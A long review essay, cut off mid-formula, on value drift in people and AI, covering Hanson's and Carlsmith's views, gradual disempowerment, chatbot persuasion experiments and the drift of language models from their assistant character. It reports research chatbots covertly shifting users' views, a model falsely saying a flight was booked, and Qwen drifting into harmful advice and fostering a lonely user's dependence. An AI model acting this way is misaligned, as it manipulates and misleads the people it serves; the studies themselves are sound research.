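The economist Robin Hanson thinks people who worry about AI's values overlook how little control they have over anyone's future values. In *AI Fear Is Mostly Fear Of Future*, he assumes that culture can shape people into very different forms, and that cultures have changed greatly over the last 100,000 years, at a pace that roughly tracks technological and economic change. He also assumes that this pace will probably increase more than fiftyfold in the next century or so. At fifty times the present pace, twenty years would bring as much cultural change as a thousand years do now. If his assumptions are right, our descendants will soon have very different values from ours, with or without AI.

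Hanson also counts AI systems among those descendants. In *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (2023), a Quillette essay, he argues that human behaviour now evolves mainly through culture, and that developers are passing on much of that culture to AI, including friendship, music, law and democracy. He adds that natural selection favours creatures that indulge their descendants, even those very different from themselves.

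This last step is weak because, as a reader objects in a comment on *Who Are Your "Descendants"?*, calling AI systems descendants doesn't show why anyone should care about them as they care about their grandchildren. Hanson uses the word for anything that inherits features from something earlier and can pass them on. He accepts that this includes a novel, and even a pebble that another pebble knocks forward. A definition this broad gives no reason to indulge something just because it is a descendant, so the important question is which features the descendants inherit.

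Hanson's challenge to be consistent is harder to dismiss. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that training an AI tells us little about what it will want once it is far more powerful. In *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?* (2025), Hanson replies that the same reasoning would count against any descendants whom selection or training had changed, including human ones. People who accept that their great-grandchildren may reject their values need a reason to hold AI to a stricter standard.

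This doesn't make drift good, and in *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?* (2023), also for Quillette, Hanson allows that a proposal to halt or centrally control change may be worth considering. He argues that AI would not be the fundamental problem. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith draws the opposite practical lesson in his essay series on otherness and control. He argues that if human values would drift until the future was worthless by our standards, anyone who cares about the future has a reason to steer human change as well. Hanson's comparison would then extend the worry about AI to everything else.

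A natural response is that we are glad the ancient Greeks didn't fix our values to match theirs. Carlsmith thinks this is a bad test, because nearly everyone is glad to have the values they have. Beings who wanted to maximise suffering would also be glad that nobody had stopped them from wanting it. He asks instead whether the Greeks would approve of our values after reflection. Perhaps Aristotle, who defended slavery, would have come to see that it was wrong if someone had explained why. If so, preventing abolition would have been a mistake by his own standards.

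Hanson can't easily use this defence, because he attributes past changes mostly to competition and circumstance, and little to reason. If he is right, we can't infer much from past changes about whether we would endorse future ones. Carlsmith suspects that Hanson overestimates how horrified the Greeks would be. Carlsmith is also uneasy about controlling future people's values, and says that steering should leave room for moral progress, which again raises the question of which changes are legitimate, this time for whole generations.

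### Human minds and human speed

Another reply to Hanson is that past drift had limits that AI may remove. New values could spread only among humans, who got hungry, raised children and feared death, so a value that few people could live by didn't spread far. An AI system could act on standards that no human would adopt.

Hanson answers that culture makes people very pliable too, and that developers will design AI systems to think and act roughly like humans so that they fit into human roles. Carlsmith thinks Hanson is too quick to infer that systems that fit into the economy will have values similar to those of humans. For example, a system could keep a charity's accounts perfectly without caring whether anyone benefits from its work.

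Past drift was also slow enough for people to respond to it. If a thousand years of cultural change happened between a woman's fortieth and sixtieth birthdays, she would have little time to examine the new values, argue against them or decide what to teach her children. Hanson says he isn't sure why clock time should matter, rather than how much the creatures involved experience. One answer is that legitimate change is change people can slow, stop or redirect. On that view, the same total change can be acceptable over a millennium and unacceptable over twenty years. Hanson himself expects that rapid change could bring living people into conflict with more powerful descendants.

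These replies show that AI could make drift worse, though they don't show that human drift was harmless. They are also weaker if most of the acceleration would happen without AI, as Hanson believes.

### When institutions no longer need people

In Hanson's future, someone could still be in control, even if we would dislike their values. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a future in which people may keep their values but lose the power to make society serve them.

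They argue that people keep institutions in line partly through deliberate control, such as voting and choosing what to buy, and partly because institutions need people. A government needs taxpayers and soldiers, and a company needs workers, all of whom can refuse to cooperate whether or not the ruler or employer is kind. A religion or a style of music also needs people to pass it on, so a culture that destroys its followers tends to disappear with them.

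AI could remove that dependence by doing the work. Oil-rich states are a partial comparison, because a government that lives on oil revenue has less need to bargain with taxpayers. Companies and states that replace people with cheaper, more capable AI may also outcompete those that don't. These effects can reinforce one another, since economic power shapes culture and politics, which in turn affect the economy. Kulveit and colleagues think the eventual loss of influence could be effectively irreversible.

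David Duvenaud, who co-wrote the paper, argued in an interview recorded in August 2025 that people could lose control even if every AI faithfully followed its operator's goals. Alice's assistant might understand her perfectly and help her vote for the candidate she prefers, but that would do her little good if the government no longer depended on people like her. Pairs like Alice and her assistant could also contribute to the loss of control. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) suggests that human-AI teams might outcompete people working alone even when the teams' work reflects human values less well.

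Institutions could also diverge from human values by failing to change with them. In *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026), Subramanyam Sahoo warns that AI systems allocating resources in 2050 may still serve the values of 2026, after people's values have changed. This risk of society-wide lock-in makes a simple anchor an unattractive remedy for gradual disempowerment, because people would need to preserve their ability to change what institutions do.

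### Whether people would resist

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kulveit and colleagues model only feedback that makes the problem worse and say little about people noticing what is happening and organising against it. As examples of such resistance, he points to the Luddites, English textile workers who destroyed machinery in 1811 and 1812, and to the American screenwriters who bargained for rules on AI in 2023. He also expects countries to diverge, because the European Union, China and the United States have very different institutions, which makes a uniform, worldwide loss of influence less likely.

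The objection is a good one, but its historical examples only partly support it. Jedlička accepts that the direct impact of machine-breaking was often short-lived, and the Luddites' employers still needed workers. A strike has force because someone needs the strikers, and AI might remove that need. Resistance would therefore have the best chance early, while people still have something to withhold.

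*Preconditions of Gradual Disempowerment* questions whether present institutions are aligned well enough with people for corrective feedback to work, as Kulveit and colleagues' argument assumes. If a government already ignores most of its citizens, AI has less alignment to destroy, and preserving the present arrangement would be a poor goal.

Dependence on AI alone does not establish the conclusion either. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) reserves the term "permanent disempowerment" for cases where people have lost meaningful influence and have no realistic way to regain it. A city that lets AI run its buses but can still replace the system or change the routes has not reached that point, though it gets closer if it dismisses everyone who knows how to run buses.

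### Changing what gets selected

Hanson's argument and that of Kulveit and colleagues both rely on competition to drive change, so one reply is to change what competition rewards. The philosopher Maarten Boudry makes this case in a passage from *The Selfish Machine* that a reader quotes in response to Hanson's 2025 essay. He compares AI to dogs, which evolved under breeders who controlled which dogs reproduced and mostly selected friendly ones. Boudry thinks AI is still domesticated in the same way, because designers, consumers and regulators decide which systems survive.

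When OpenAI withdrew its sycophantic update to GPT-4o, it acted much like a breeder removing a bad dog from the breeding line. But users' approval had helped produce that update, so human control over selection doesn't guarantee good results. The comparison would weaken if developers let AI systems decide how to build their successors.

In *On Evolved Values*, Hanson argues that even a strong world government would not end selection. If it decided who could reproduce, descendants would evolve to gain influence over it. This seems right, but law can still be useful. How a system wins a regulator's favour depends on what the regulator checks and how easy the regulator is to fool or capture. For example, rewarding honesty under surprise inspections selects for different traits than rewarding pleasant answers.

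Coordination is the harder part, because a country that requires human judges, or a company that keeps human managers, may fall behind competitors that don't. Kulveit and colleagues therefore treat regulation and coordination as ways to gain time, and doubt that they are a lasting solution. Law can overcome this competitive pressure only if enough competitors accept the same limits, or if people value human involvement enough to pay for it.

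### Observations that would separate these views

Hanson's comparison between AI and human descendants would gain support if AI systems stayed within the range of values found in human cultures after many rounds of training on one another's output. Researchers could test this by putting the same moral questions to successive models and to people from many societies. If the models moved steadily outside the human range, the claim that AI raises no new kind of problem would look much weaker. The comparison also depends on how human values changed in the past. The more that changes such as the abolition of slavery followed from arguments people could accept on reflection, the less past drift resembles mere competition.

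The most useful evidence on gradual disempowerment would come from places where institutions already need people less. Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking how much economic, cultural and political activity AI carries out, and how well people can still influence the results. A rising AI share would confirm their argument only if institutions also became less responsive to people, for example if governments ignored elections more often as their revenue from human labour fell. Norway is an encouraging case for people who hope law can prevent this, since it was already a democracy when it found oil and has remained one. A better test would be whether rules requiring human control survive when a competitor without them can do the same work at a tenth of the cost.

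## How much an AI changes a person's values, and what protects them

The biggest measured effects of AI on people's values so far come from experiments in which chatbots discussed moral questions with people. In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) built two such chatbots from OpenAI's GPT-4o. One reasoned from deontology, the view that some acts are wrong however much good they do, and the other from utilitarianism, the view that the right act is the one that does the most good overall.

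In the first study, 124 people judged 20 dilemmas on their own. A week later, they discussed each dilemma with one of the chatbots and then judged it again. Two weeks after that, they judged all 20 on their own again.

### Telling concern for rules from concern for outcomes

Someone who approves of a harmful act that would save several lives may care a great deal about saving lives, or may not be much bothered by harm. Lyu and colleagues used a method called process dissociation to distinguish these explanations. In ten of their dilemmas, the harmful act produces the best outcome, so utilitarianism and deontology conflict. The other ten describe similar acts that do too little good to justify the harm, so they are wrong under both theories.

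Let $U$ be the probability that concern for outcomes settles a person's answer, and $D$ the probability that a rule against harm settles it when outcomes do not. Where the theories agree, either concern leads her to reject the act. Where they conflict, only the rule does. So

$$P(\text{reject} \mid \text{agree}) = U + (1-U)D, \qquad P(\text{reject} \mid \text{conflict}) = (1-U)D.$$

Subtracting the conflict figure from the agreement figure gives $U$, and dividing the conflict figure by $1-U$ gives $D$.

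Suppose two people each reject five of the ten acts in the conflicting dilemmas. Ann also rejects nine of the ten acts that both theories condemn, so her $U$ is $0.9 - 0.5 = 0.4$ and her $D$ is $0.5/0.6$, or about 0.83. Ben rejects only six of those ten, so his $U$ is 0.1 and his $D$ is about 0.56. They would get the same score if only their answers to the conflicting dilemmas were counted, although Ben accepts harm even when it achieves little. $D$ can't be calculated when $U$ is 1, because that would mean dividing by zero, and Lyu and colleagues left out five people across their two studies who gave only utilitarian answers.

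In the first study, each chatbot strengthened the inclination it argued from and left the other roughly unchanged. Right after the discussions, people who had talked to the rule-based chatbot scored higher on deontological inclination than people who had talked to the outcome-based one. The gap was $d = 0.90$, where $d$ is the difference between the two averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much people's scores vary. This puts the average user of the rule-based chatbot above about 82% of the other chatbot's users. Users of the outcome-based chatbot scored higher on utilitarian inclination, with a gap of 0.98. Two weeks later, the gap had shrunk to 0.53 for deontological inclination and 0.73 for utilitarian inclination.

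These are large effects, but the follow-up used the same dilemmas people had already talked through, so some participants may have remembered their earlier conclusions and repeated them. The first study also had no group that judged the dilemmas without a chatbot.

The second study, with 274 Americans, did include a group who judged the dilemmas alone. Users of the rule-based chatbot scored 0.77 higher than this group on deontological inclination, and users of the outcome-based chatbot scored 0.67 higher than it on utilitarian inclination. All participants then rated 11 proposed policies, including abortion rights, gun restrictions, the death penalty and the torture of terrorists. According to the researchers' statistical model, the rise in deontological inclination made people less willing to vote for each one, while the rise in utilitarian inclination had no significant effect on any of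 them.

It is odd for one person to turn against all of these policies, since no political party opposes them all. Lyu and colleagues suggest that people who become more worried about doing wrong prefer to leave the law as it is. If so, the rule-based chatbot changed something broader than opinions about particular dilemmas, because the chatbots had not tried to persuade anyone about these policies. However, the estimated effects were modest, at most about half a point on a seven-point scale, and people rated the policies immediately after the dilemmas. Lyu and colleagues assigned the chatbots at random but could not assign the inclinations, so effects attributed to an inclination in their model may have other causes.

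### A chatbot that always argued toward the middle

Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, explicitly instructed a chatbot to shift people's judgements. They recruited 53 people at the University of Hong Kong to rate how immoral eight everyday acts were, from 1 to 9. One act was a manager promoting a relative who performs poorly. After each rating, participants talked to the chatbot for five minutes and then rated the act again. The chatbot tried to change their rating for four of the acts, and only made small talk about topics such as cats and dogs for the other four. About two weeks later, 47 of the participants rated the acts once more.

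The chatbot argued for leniency when someone's first rating was above 5 and for strictness when it was below 5. When it argued for strictness, the average rating rose from 3.2 to 4.4, and was 4.7 two weeks later. When it argued for leniency, the average fell from 7.5 to 7.0 and then to 6.8. The average for the small-talk acts barely changed. Participants found the two kinds of conversation equally convincing, which suggests that most did not notice the attempt to persuade them.

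This design is flawed because the chatbot always pushed people toward the middle of the scale, and ratings tend to move that way without any persuasion, an effect called regression to the mean. Someone who gives an act 9 may have been in an unusually severe mood, so her next rating will probably be lower. The steady average for the small-talk acts doesn't rule this effect out, because falls in high ratings and rises in low ones would cancel out.

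In a supplementary test, Teng and colleagues therefore split the small-talk acts into those first rated above 5 and those first rated below it. Neither set changed significantly during the session, so regression to the mean does not explain the immediate effect. Over the next two weeks, however, the small-talk acts that had started above 5 fell significantly, while the acts that the chatbot had argued about held steady. Teng and colleagues conclude that the persuasion lasted. But if high ratings fall within two weeks anyway, the chatbot explains less of the total drop than the raw figures suggest. Among acts that started below 5, those the chatbot had argued about did not differ significantly from the rest.

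A better test would compare the full two-week change with the change in ratings that started equally high or low but that the chatbot didn't try to shift. Another comparison group could think about each act for five minutes without the chatbot, because some people may change their minds whenever they think harder about a case. The experiment gives good evidence that a chatbot can change moral judgements within minutes, but much weaker evidence about how much of that change lasts.

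### How much is left months later

Other studies with longer follow-ups suggest that most of the effect of a single conversation fades. In the dilemma study by Lyu and colleagues, about 72% of the rise in deontological inclination and 81% of the rise in utilitarian inclination remained after two weeks. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026), people discussed social media with a chatbot that secretly favoured it, and 60% of the effect remained after three weeks. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), British adults kept 36% to 42% of the change after a month. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) had the longest follow-up, five to ten months after the conversation. By then, the AI's effect on attitudes had fallen from 12.9 percentage points to 1.9, about 15%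 of the original. Human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero.

These studies covered different subjects and measured change in different ways, so the figures do not form a single curve. Still, they matter for someone who talks to an assistant for years, because repeated persuasion adds up differently depending on whether the fading ever stops. Suppose one persuasive conversation a month moves Alice by 0.36 standard deviations, and 40% of any accumulated change survives each month. Her total change levels off at

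$$\frac{0.36}{1-0.4} = 0.6$$

standard deviations, however many years it goes on. If 15% of each conversation's effect never fades, each adds about 0.05 for good, and twelve of them add about 0.65 in a year. Hearing the same arguments again would presumably have less effect each time, so neither sum is a forecast. Nobody has yet run the experiment that would show which is closer to the truth.

### Eight weeks with a persuasive assistant

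In most persuasion experiments, the researchers choose the subject of conversation. Velez and colleagues tested persuasion when people could talk about whatever they liked. They built an assistant with the usual features of a commercial one, and 3,160 registered voters in three American states used it for four weeks before the experiment began. For the next eight weeks, one group's assistant argued against each user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. Everyone else had an ordinary assistant, and at the end some of them had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income.

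Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved people's views by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation moved them by 0.36. On a yes-or-no question about paying everyone $1,500 a month, these effects were about 1 and 21 percentage points, respectively.

Much of the difference arose because basic income seldom came up. The assistant mentioned it in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the people it was supposed to persuade never saw it mentioned, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to create more openings. Velez and colleagues estimate that the hidden persuasion moved even the people it reached by only 0.068 standard deviations. People whose habits gave the assistant more openings received more than twice as many persuasive messages as those with the fewest, but their views changed no more. When the hidden persuader brought up basic income,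 it typically wrote 54 words about it per conversation, compared with 212 for the open persuader.

This is the best evidence so far that covert persuasion is weak in ordinary use, and it should lower estimates from studies that paid people to argue with a chatbot. It is weaker evidence about an assistant with a general slant. An argument for basic income fits only into conversations about money or work, but a habit of weighing everything by its effect on the user's own goals could affect advice about jobs, holidays and ageing parents. Velez and colleagues point out that outside auditors could detect a broad political slant more easily because it would appear in so many answers. A slant in values might be harder to recognise, since much of it would look like ordinary good advice.

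Familiarity alone also doesn't seem to make people much more willing to take advice. In *Tailored to you* (2026), people who returned to a chatbot over several sessions took its advice slightly more often each time, with an effect of only $d = 0.08$. In the first session, personalised versions of the chatbot influenced people's decisions less than the ordinary version did. These results are somewhat reassuring about the early weeks of using an assistant. But even the study of basic income covered only twelve weeks, so any claim about what happens over five years is an extrapolation.

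### Changed answers and changed lives

Most of these experiments measured judgements or political attitudes, which are only loosely connected to a person's values. In *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults* (2026), more than 30% of participants completely reversed a moral judgement after reading a language model's counterarguments. But the judgements concerned artificial dilemmas about sacrificing one person to save others. Someone can change her mind about diverting a runaway trolley and still treat her colleagues, children and money as she did before. The experiment also had no group that read counterarguments from people, so the model may have been no more persuasive than a person.

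What people do is stronger evidence. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* included a study in which AI and professional canvassers tried to persuade people to donate to charity. When the researchers offered participants a new donation decision about four and a half months later, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect. If the conversations had made people more generous in general, they should have given more in the new decision.

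*Deflecting the Value Compass*, which found the short-lived shift in priorities described earlier, measured values more directly. Its 200 participants advised strangers on difficult choices, such as whether to take a better job in another city when a partner wants to stay. They also completed a questionnaire based on Schwartz's theory of values. Some discussed one of the choices with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, whose instructions were to help them think and never recommend anything. Compared with participants who only read a fixed text written by AI, they shifted toward personal concerns ($d = 0.37$ to $0.51$), mostly because they gave more weight to achievement and power.

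The shift faded quickly, which suggests that the participants' lasting values stayed the same. The researchers distinguish a person's lasting order of values, which usually changes over years, from the values that are active while she makes a particular decision. If Alice consults an assistant before every important decision, a temporary shift could affect all of them. She might move to another city, leave a partner and change careers under its influence, even if every questionnaire she filled in between conversations showed the same values as before. We don't know whether this happens outside the laboratory, because participants had only one conversation and gave advice about other people's lives.

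A single session can sometimes affect reported values for longer. The same paper cites a 30-minute exercise, without AI, whose effects on people's value priorities were still detectable four weeks later. Such exercises ask people directly to think about particular values, whereas an assistant usually helps with some other task. No experiment has yet shown that ordinary use of an assistant permanently changes anyone's broader values, but almost none have lasted long enough to tell.

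### When a warning helps

Two experiments led by Sterling Williams-Ceci of Cornell University suggest that the simplest protection against an assistant's influence, telling people about it, is inadequate. Dolan (2026) describes them in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*. In the first experiment, 1,485 people wrote or read about standardised testing in education. Some wrote with a tool that suggested phrases in favour of testing, which they could accept by pressing a key. Their opinions ended up nearly half a point closer to the tool's position, on a five-point scale, than those of people who wrote without help. Even the roughly 30% who accepted none of its suggestions shifted. Reading the same arguments as a list had less effect.

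The second experiment measured the opinions of 1,097 people weeks before they wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. The researchers warned some of them before they wrote that the tool was biased and told others straight afterwards. Neither group's opinions shifted less than those of people who received no warning. Most people who used a biased tool thought its suggestions were balanced and denied that it had affected them.

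One possible explanation is that people infer their opinions partly from what they have just written. Another is that recently seen arguments come to mind more easily. A warning might not interrupt either process, because people can know that a tool is biased without knowing which of their thoughts came from it. The experiments did not establish which explanation is right, and they measured opinions only in the short term.

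Warnings can still work in other settings. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* describes experiments in which people classified tissue samples with help from an AI that made systematic mistakes, then classified more samples alone. People who were warned about errors picked up less of the AI's bias. Tissue samples have a correct classification, so people who expect errors can check by looking more closely at the cells. They have nothing similar to check against when the task is an essay on the death penalty. Warnings are therefore more promising for the false beliefs that turned Bob into a conspiracy theorist than for a gradual change in what he cares about.

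People may notice some persuasion even without a warning. In the basic income experiment, users of the covertly persuasive assistant were slightly more likely to say it was trying to persuade them, by 0.13 standard deviations, and slightly less willing to keep using it. They still sent about as many messages as everyone else during the experiment. Such suspicion might eventually hurt a manipulative company's business, but it would protect any one user only slowly.

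### Assistants that ask instead of advise

An assistant could also let users reach their own conclusions. *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* (2026) found that AI-led reflection increased people's intellectual humility, roughly their readiness to accept that they may be wrong. The effect was moderate, with a standardised size of 0.41, and had not detectably faded two weeks later. This could help prevent lock-in, in which reasons no longer change a person's views. But it could also make people easier to persuade, because those who doubt their own judgement may rely more on the assistant's. The benefit depends on whether they become more willing to question the assistant's judgement as well as their own.

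Questions can steer people too, and much of the persuasion in the Hong Kong experiment took that form. Teng and colleagues told the chatbot to raise considerations "through questions and comparisons" and never to reveal which way it was pushing. Ending each reply with an open question also kept the conversation going. An assistant that asks Alice only whether a strict diet is making her unhappy can lead her toward the burger without ever recommending one. *Deflecting the Value Compass* shows that even a model not told to favour a side can shift people's priorities while helping them think.

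The assistant would do better to ask Alice what she thinks before offering its own considerations. In *Deflecting the Value Compass*, every conversation began with a fixed request for the main things to weigh, so the model chose the first considerations. If people had written their own list first, they could have compared it with the model's. An assistant could also tell its user why it is asking a question, which would make it harder to steer the user covertly.

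### Commitments made in advance

Psychiatry has the most practical experience with instructions that people write to bind themselves. A woman with bipolar disorder may write, while she is well, that she wants treatment during a manic episode even if she refuses it at the time. Psychiatric advance directives set out a patient's wishes for a future crisis, and those that ask clinicians to override a later refusal are called self-binding directives. Advance crisis planning reduced compulsory admissions in some randomised trials and made no clear difference in others. The evidence is more about admissions and care than about whether the documents kept anyone's values stable.

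The comparison with value drift is imperfect because a manic episode has recognisable signs and usually ends. Doctors can judge whether it has begun, and the patient can say afterwards whether she is glad they followed her instructions. If Alice slowly comes to care less about her health, there may be no clear beginning, no recovery and no later time when she is indisputably herself and can judge the result. An instruction to resist all such change would raise the same problem as the promise Parfit's Russian asked his wife to make.

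A directive for an AI assistant would therefore be easier to defend if it responded to events that other people can check. If Alice cancels plans with friends for a month, for example, her directive could have the assistant suggest that she call her sister. It could also require a delay before the assistant helps her empty her savings account. Neither instruction requires the assistant to decide which of her values are authentic, and she can still do what she wants after the call or the delay. But the directive will miss changes she didn't anticipate when she wrote it.

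A dated statement of Alice's values requires even less of the assistant. People tend to remember their old opinions as closer to their present ones than they were, so she may not notice a slow change. In the second writing experiment, the researchers could detect a shift because they had recorded people's opinions weeks earlier. A statement written in January could let Alice do the same, although she would still have to work out whether the assistant or something else had caused any change.

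Such a statement would be most useful if it described choices as well as ideals. Nearly everyone would write that family matters, and would write it again ten years later. A sentence like "I would turn down a promotion that meant seeing my children only at weekends" is specific enough that she could later disagree with it. She should also write the statement without AI. In *Deflecting the Value Compass*, the advice people wrote after talking to a model retained words and ideas from their own conversation. A statement of values written with AI could do the same, and would then contain some of the influence it was supposed to reveal.

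Rereading the statement shouldn't commit her to it. If she now disagrees with it, she can ask herself what changed her mind, and whether she could explain the reasons to someone who knew her when she wrote it. Good reasons are some evidence that the change was legitimate. If she can't think of any, that doesn't prove she was manipulated, since people often change through experience without being able to say how.

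### Breaks from AI and the company of other people

Some protections don't require a person to detect any influence. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 625 American ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either one day or fourteen days. A browser extension blocked more than thirty of these assistants. Among the participants, 84% said they used ChatGPT most often for productivity, and only 3.2% of the conversations the researchers collected were about relationships or personal reflection, so company was not their main reason for using AI.

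People who gave up AI for two weeks became slightly less lonely (by 0.10 standard deviations) than those who gave it up for a day. Two weeks after the break, the difference was still there, at 0.16. They also met more people in person and reported more social support, while the time they spent working did not change significantly. Asked how their social lives had changed, about 8% said they had turned to other people for help or conversation they would otherwise have sought from AI. Some asked relatives for recipes or exchanged ideas with colleagues. The effect on loneliness was larger among people with older ChatGPT accounts, but did not depend on how much time they spent using AI each day.

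These results call for caution. Participants knew which group they were in, and all had agreed in advance to accept money for giving up AI. They could earn $80 for the two-week break but $5.71 for the single day. In the main study, 26% of the one-day group dropped out before the final survey, compared with 14% of the two-week group. The researchers adjusted for missing answers, but the effects are small enough that these differences between the groups could matter.

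The experiment by Zhao and colleagues suggests how a break might protect people's values, but it doesn't show that a break does, because it didn't measure values. If Alice asks her assistant what to cook, she gets a recipe, while her sister might also mention that Alice used to love cooking and has seemed tired lately. In the Friedkin and Johnsen model described earlier, each person's opinion moves toward a weighted average of the opinions around her. Asking the assistant instead of her sister would shift some of the sister's weight to the assistant, even if Alice and the assistant never discuss anything moral.

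Other people can be a bad influence. Tom's new friends in the militant movement would tell him he had never been more himself. A person is probably better protected by several people who disagree with one another, some of whom have known her for a long time, than by any single adviser. They can notice changes that a questionnaire would not cover, for example that she no longer laughs at herself. Their advantage over an assistant shrinks if they all consult the same model before they talk to her.

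### Testing for drift with the assistant switched off

Breaks can also serve as tests. Di Santi and Florida (2026), in *Cognitive Amplification vs Cognitive Delegation in Human-AI Systems*, propose checking from time to time how well people perform without AI. They define a drift rate as

$$\text{HCDR} = \frac{Q_H(t_2) - Q_H(t_1)}{t_2 - t_1},$$

where $Q_H(t)$ is a person's unaided performance at time $t$. If a doctor diagnoses 80% of cases correctly by herself and 74% two years later, her drift rate is −3 percentage points a year. Her results with AI might have improved over the same period, which would hide the decline.

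Di Santi and Florida designed this test for skills, and it needs two changes to work for values. First, it can report only how far Alice's values moved and in which direction, because caring less about status isn't plainly bad in the way that a fall in diagnostic accuracy is. Second, it needs a comparison group, because people's values also change without AI. If Alice's concern for security rises by 0.4 points over five years, while it rises by 0.3 among similar people who don't use assistants, the assistant probably caused at most a small part of her change. Even this comparison is rough, because people who avoid AI may differ from Alice in other ways.

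Measurement error makes the test much weaker for one person than for a group. In a pre-study for *Deflecting the Value Compass*, the full 57-question survey of values had a reliability of roughly 0.9, where 1 would mean no random error. At that level, one person's score would have to change by about

$$1.96\sqrt{2(1-0.9)} \approx 0.88$$

standard deviations before chance became an unlikely explanation. That is larger than the shift toward personal concerns that the same research found. The average for a hundred people would need to change by only about 0.09. A company could therefore discover that its assistant was shifting its users' values while none of them could tell from their own results.

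Testing people only without AI would also miss temporary influence. If the assistant shifts Alice's priorities whenever she consults it and the effect then wears off, she will look unchanged on every AI-free test. Researchers would have to compare similar decisions she makes with and without the assistant. A permanent change would appear in both sets of decisions, and switching the assistant off for two weeks would not reverse it. To detect such a change, researchers would need a record of her values from before she started using AI, or a long comparison with people randomly assigned to go without it.

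The deactivation experiment could easily have included a first test of this sort by adding a questionnaire on values. About 500 people completed its final survey, enough to give a good chance of detecting a difference of a quarter of a standard deviation between the groups. The questionnaire would have detected only influence that fades within two weeks. That would still be useful to know, because almost all the existing evidence comes from giving people an AI for a few minutes, and many people have now used one for years.

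## How much an AI's own values change, and what holds them steady

An assistant's values can change too, and researchers can study this in ways that are impossible with people, such as asking a thousand copies of one model the same question. A language model's values are only stable patterns in its answers and actions. Researchers need to measure answers and actions separately, because an assistant that says honesty matters may still tell a user it has booked their flight when the booking failed.

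Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, define the two separately. A model's stated belief is its reply $y$ to a question $x$. Its behaviour is the action $a$ it chooses in a task where each option implies a view. They might ask a model whether it supports veganism, for instance, and then have it pick a restaurant. Replies vary from one attempt to the next, so both are matters of probability. If $c$ is the text a model has taken in since the first measurement, its stated belief has shifted when

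$$p(y \mid x, c) \neq p(y \mid x, \varnothing),$$

and its behaviour has shifted when the same is true with $a$ in place of $y$. Neither definition depends on whether the model has an inner life. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, also judge models only by what they do. They cite the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who argued that treating a complex system as a rational agent with goals can yield useful predictions.

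How long a change lasts depends on whether it comes from one conversation, from the assistant's stored memory or from the model's parameters.

### How firmly a model keeps its trained character

A language model first learns to continue text by all sorts of writers and characters. Further training teaches it to respond as one character, a helpful assistant. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) tested how firmly Gemma 2, Qwen 3 and Llama 3.3 keep to that character. Outsiders can inspect the internal workings of all three models.

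They had each model play 275 roles, such as an editor, a jester and a ghost, and answer 240 questions in each role. One question was how it viewed people who take credit for others' work. As a model writes, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations. Lu and colleagues averaged these over all the answers in a role, which gave them one point per role, and did the same for the model answering as itself. The Assistant Axis is the direction from the average role to the ordinary assistant:

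$$v = \bar{h}_{\text{assistant}} - \bar{h}_{\text{roles}}.$$

The researchers could have drawn such a line between any two sets of points, so it matters that they found nearly the same line in another way. They looked for the direction in which the roles differed most, without marking which point was the assistant. In all three models, that direction had bards, ghosts and similar figures at one end, and reviewers and consultants at the other. The assistant was almost at the consultants' extreme. Pushing a model's activations away from the assistant also changed how it described itself. When told to act as an economist and asked where it came from, Qwen normally answered that a lab at Alibaba had developed it, but after the push it answered that it was born in São Paulo.

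The axis exists before a model is trained to be an assistant. When the researchers pushed the activations of two models without this training toward the assistant end of the axis, the models more often described themselves as therapists or consultants and less often mentioned a religious purpose. So the trained character seems to build on helpful human characters in the text the models first learned from, and the other characters remain available.

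To see when models drift out of character, Lu and colleagues had other AI systems play users in conversations of up to 15 turns, with 100 conversations on each of four subjects. The models stayed in character when they helped with code or writing, but moved well away from it in conversations that resembled therapy and in philosophical discussions about AI. They moved most when users pressed them to reflect on their own workings, disclosed emotional vulnerability, or asked for writing in a particular voice.

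"Drift" may be a slightly misleading word for this, because a model's position seems to depend mostly on what the user has just written. The user's latest message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in where the next reply fell on the axis, but only about 10% of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous reply. In one demonstration, Qwen had accepted the role of a broker who deals in insider information. A series of ordinary practical questions brought it back into its usual range, and it then refused the next harmful request in half of the reruns. Changing the subject can therefore undo the shift, but this is little help to someone who confides in an assistant every evening, because she keeps returning to the subjects that cause the shift.

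Models that had moved further from their trained assistant character gave more harmful replies on the next turn, with a correlation of 0.39 to 0.52, while models that were close to it very rarely gave harmful replies. In one long conversation, Qwen told a simulated user whose family was worried about them that they were "a pioneer of the new kind of mind". In another, it promised a lonely user that it would be with them forever and didn't suggest that they talk to anyone else. Distance from the assistant character isn't harmful in itself, though. A model playing an angel is about as far from it as one playing a demon, but only the demon gives much bad advice.

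### Limiting how far it can stray

Lu and colleagues then built an anchor. Their method, activation capping, leaves a model alone while it is in character and pulls it back when it strays too far. For activations $h$, an axis $v$ of length 1 and a threshold $\tau$, it makes the replacement

$$h \leftarrow h - v \cdot \min(\langle h, v\rangle - \tau,\ 0),$$

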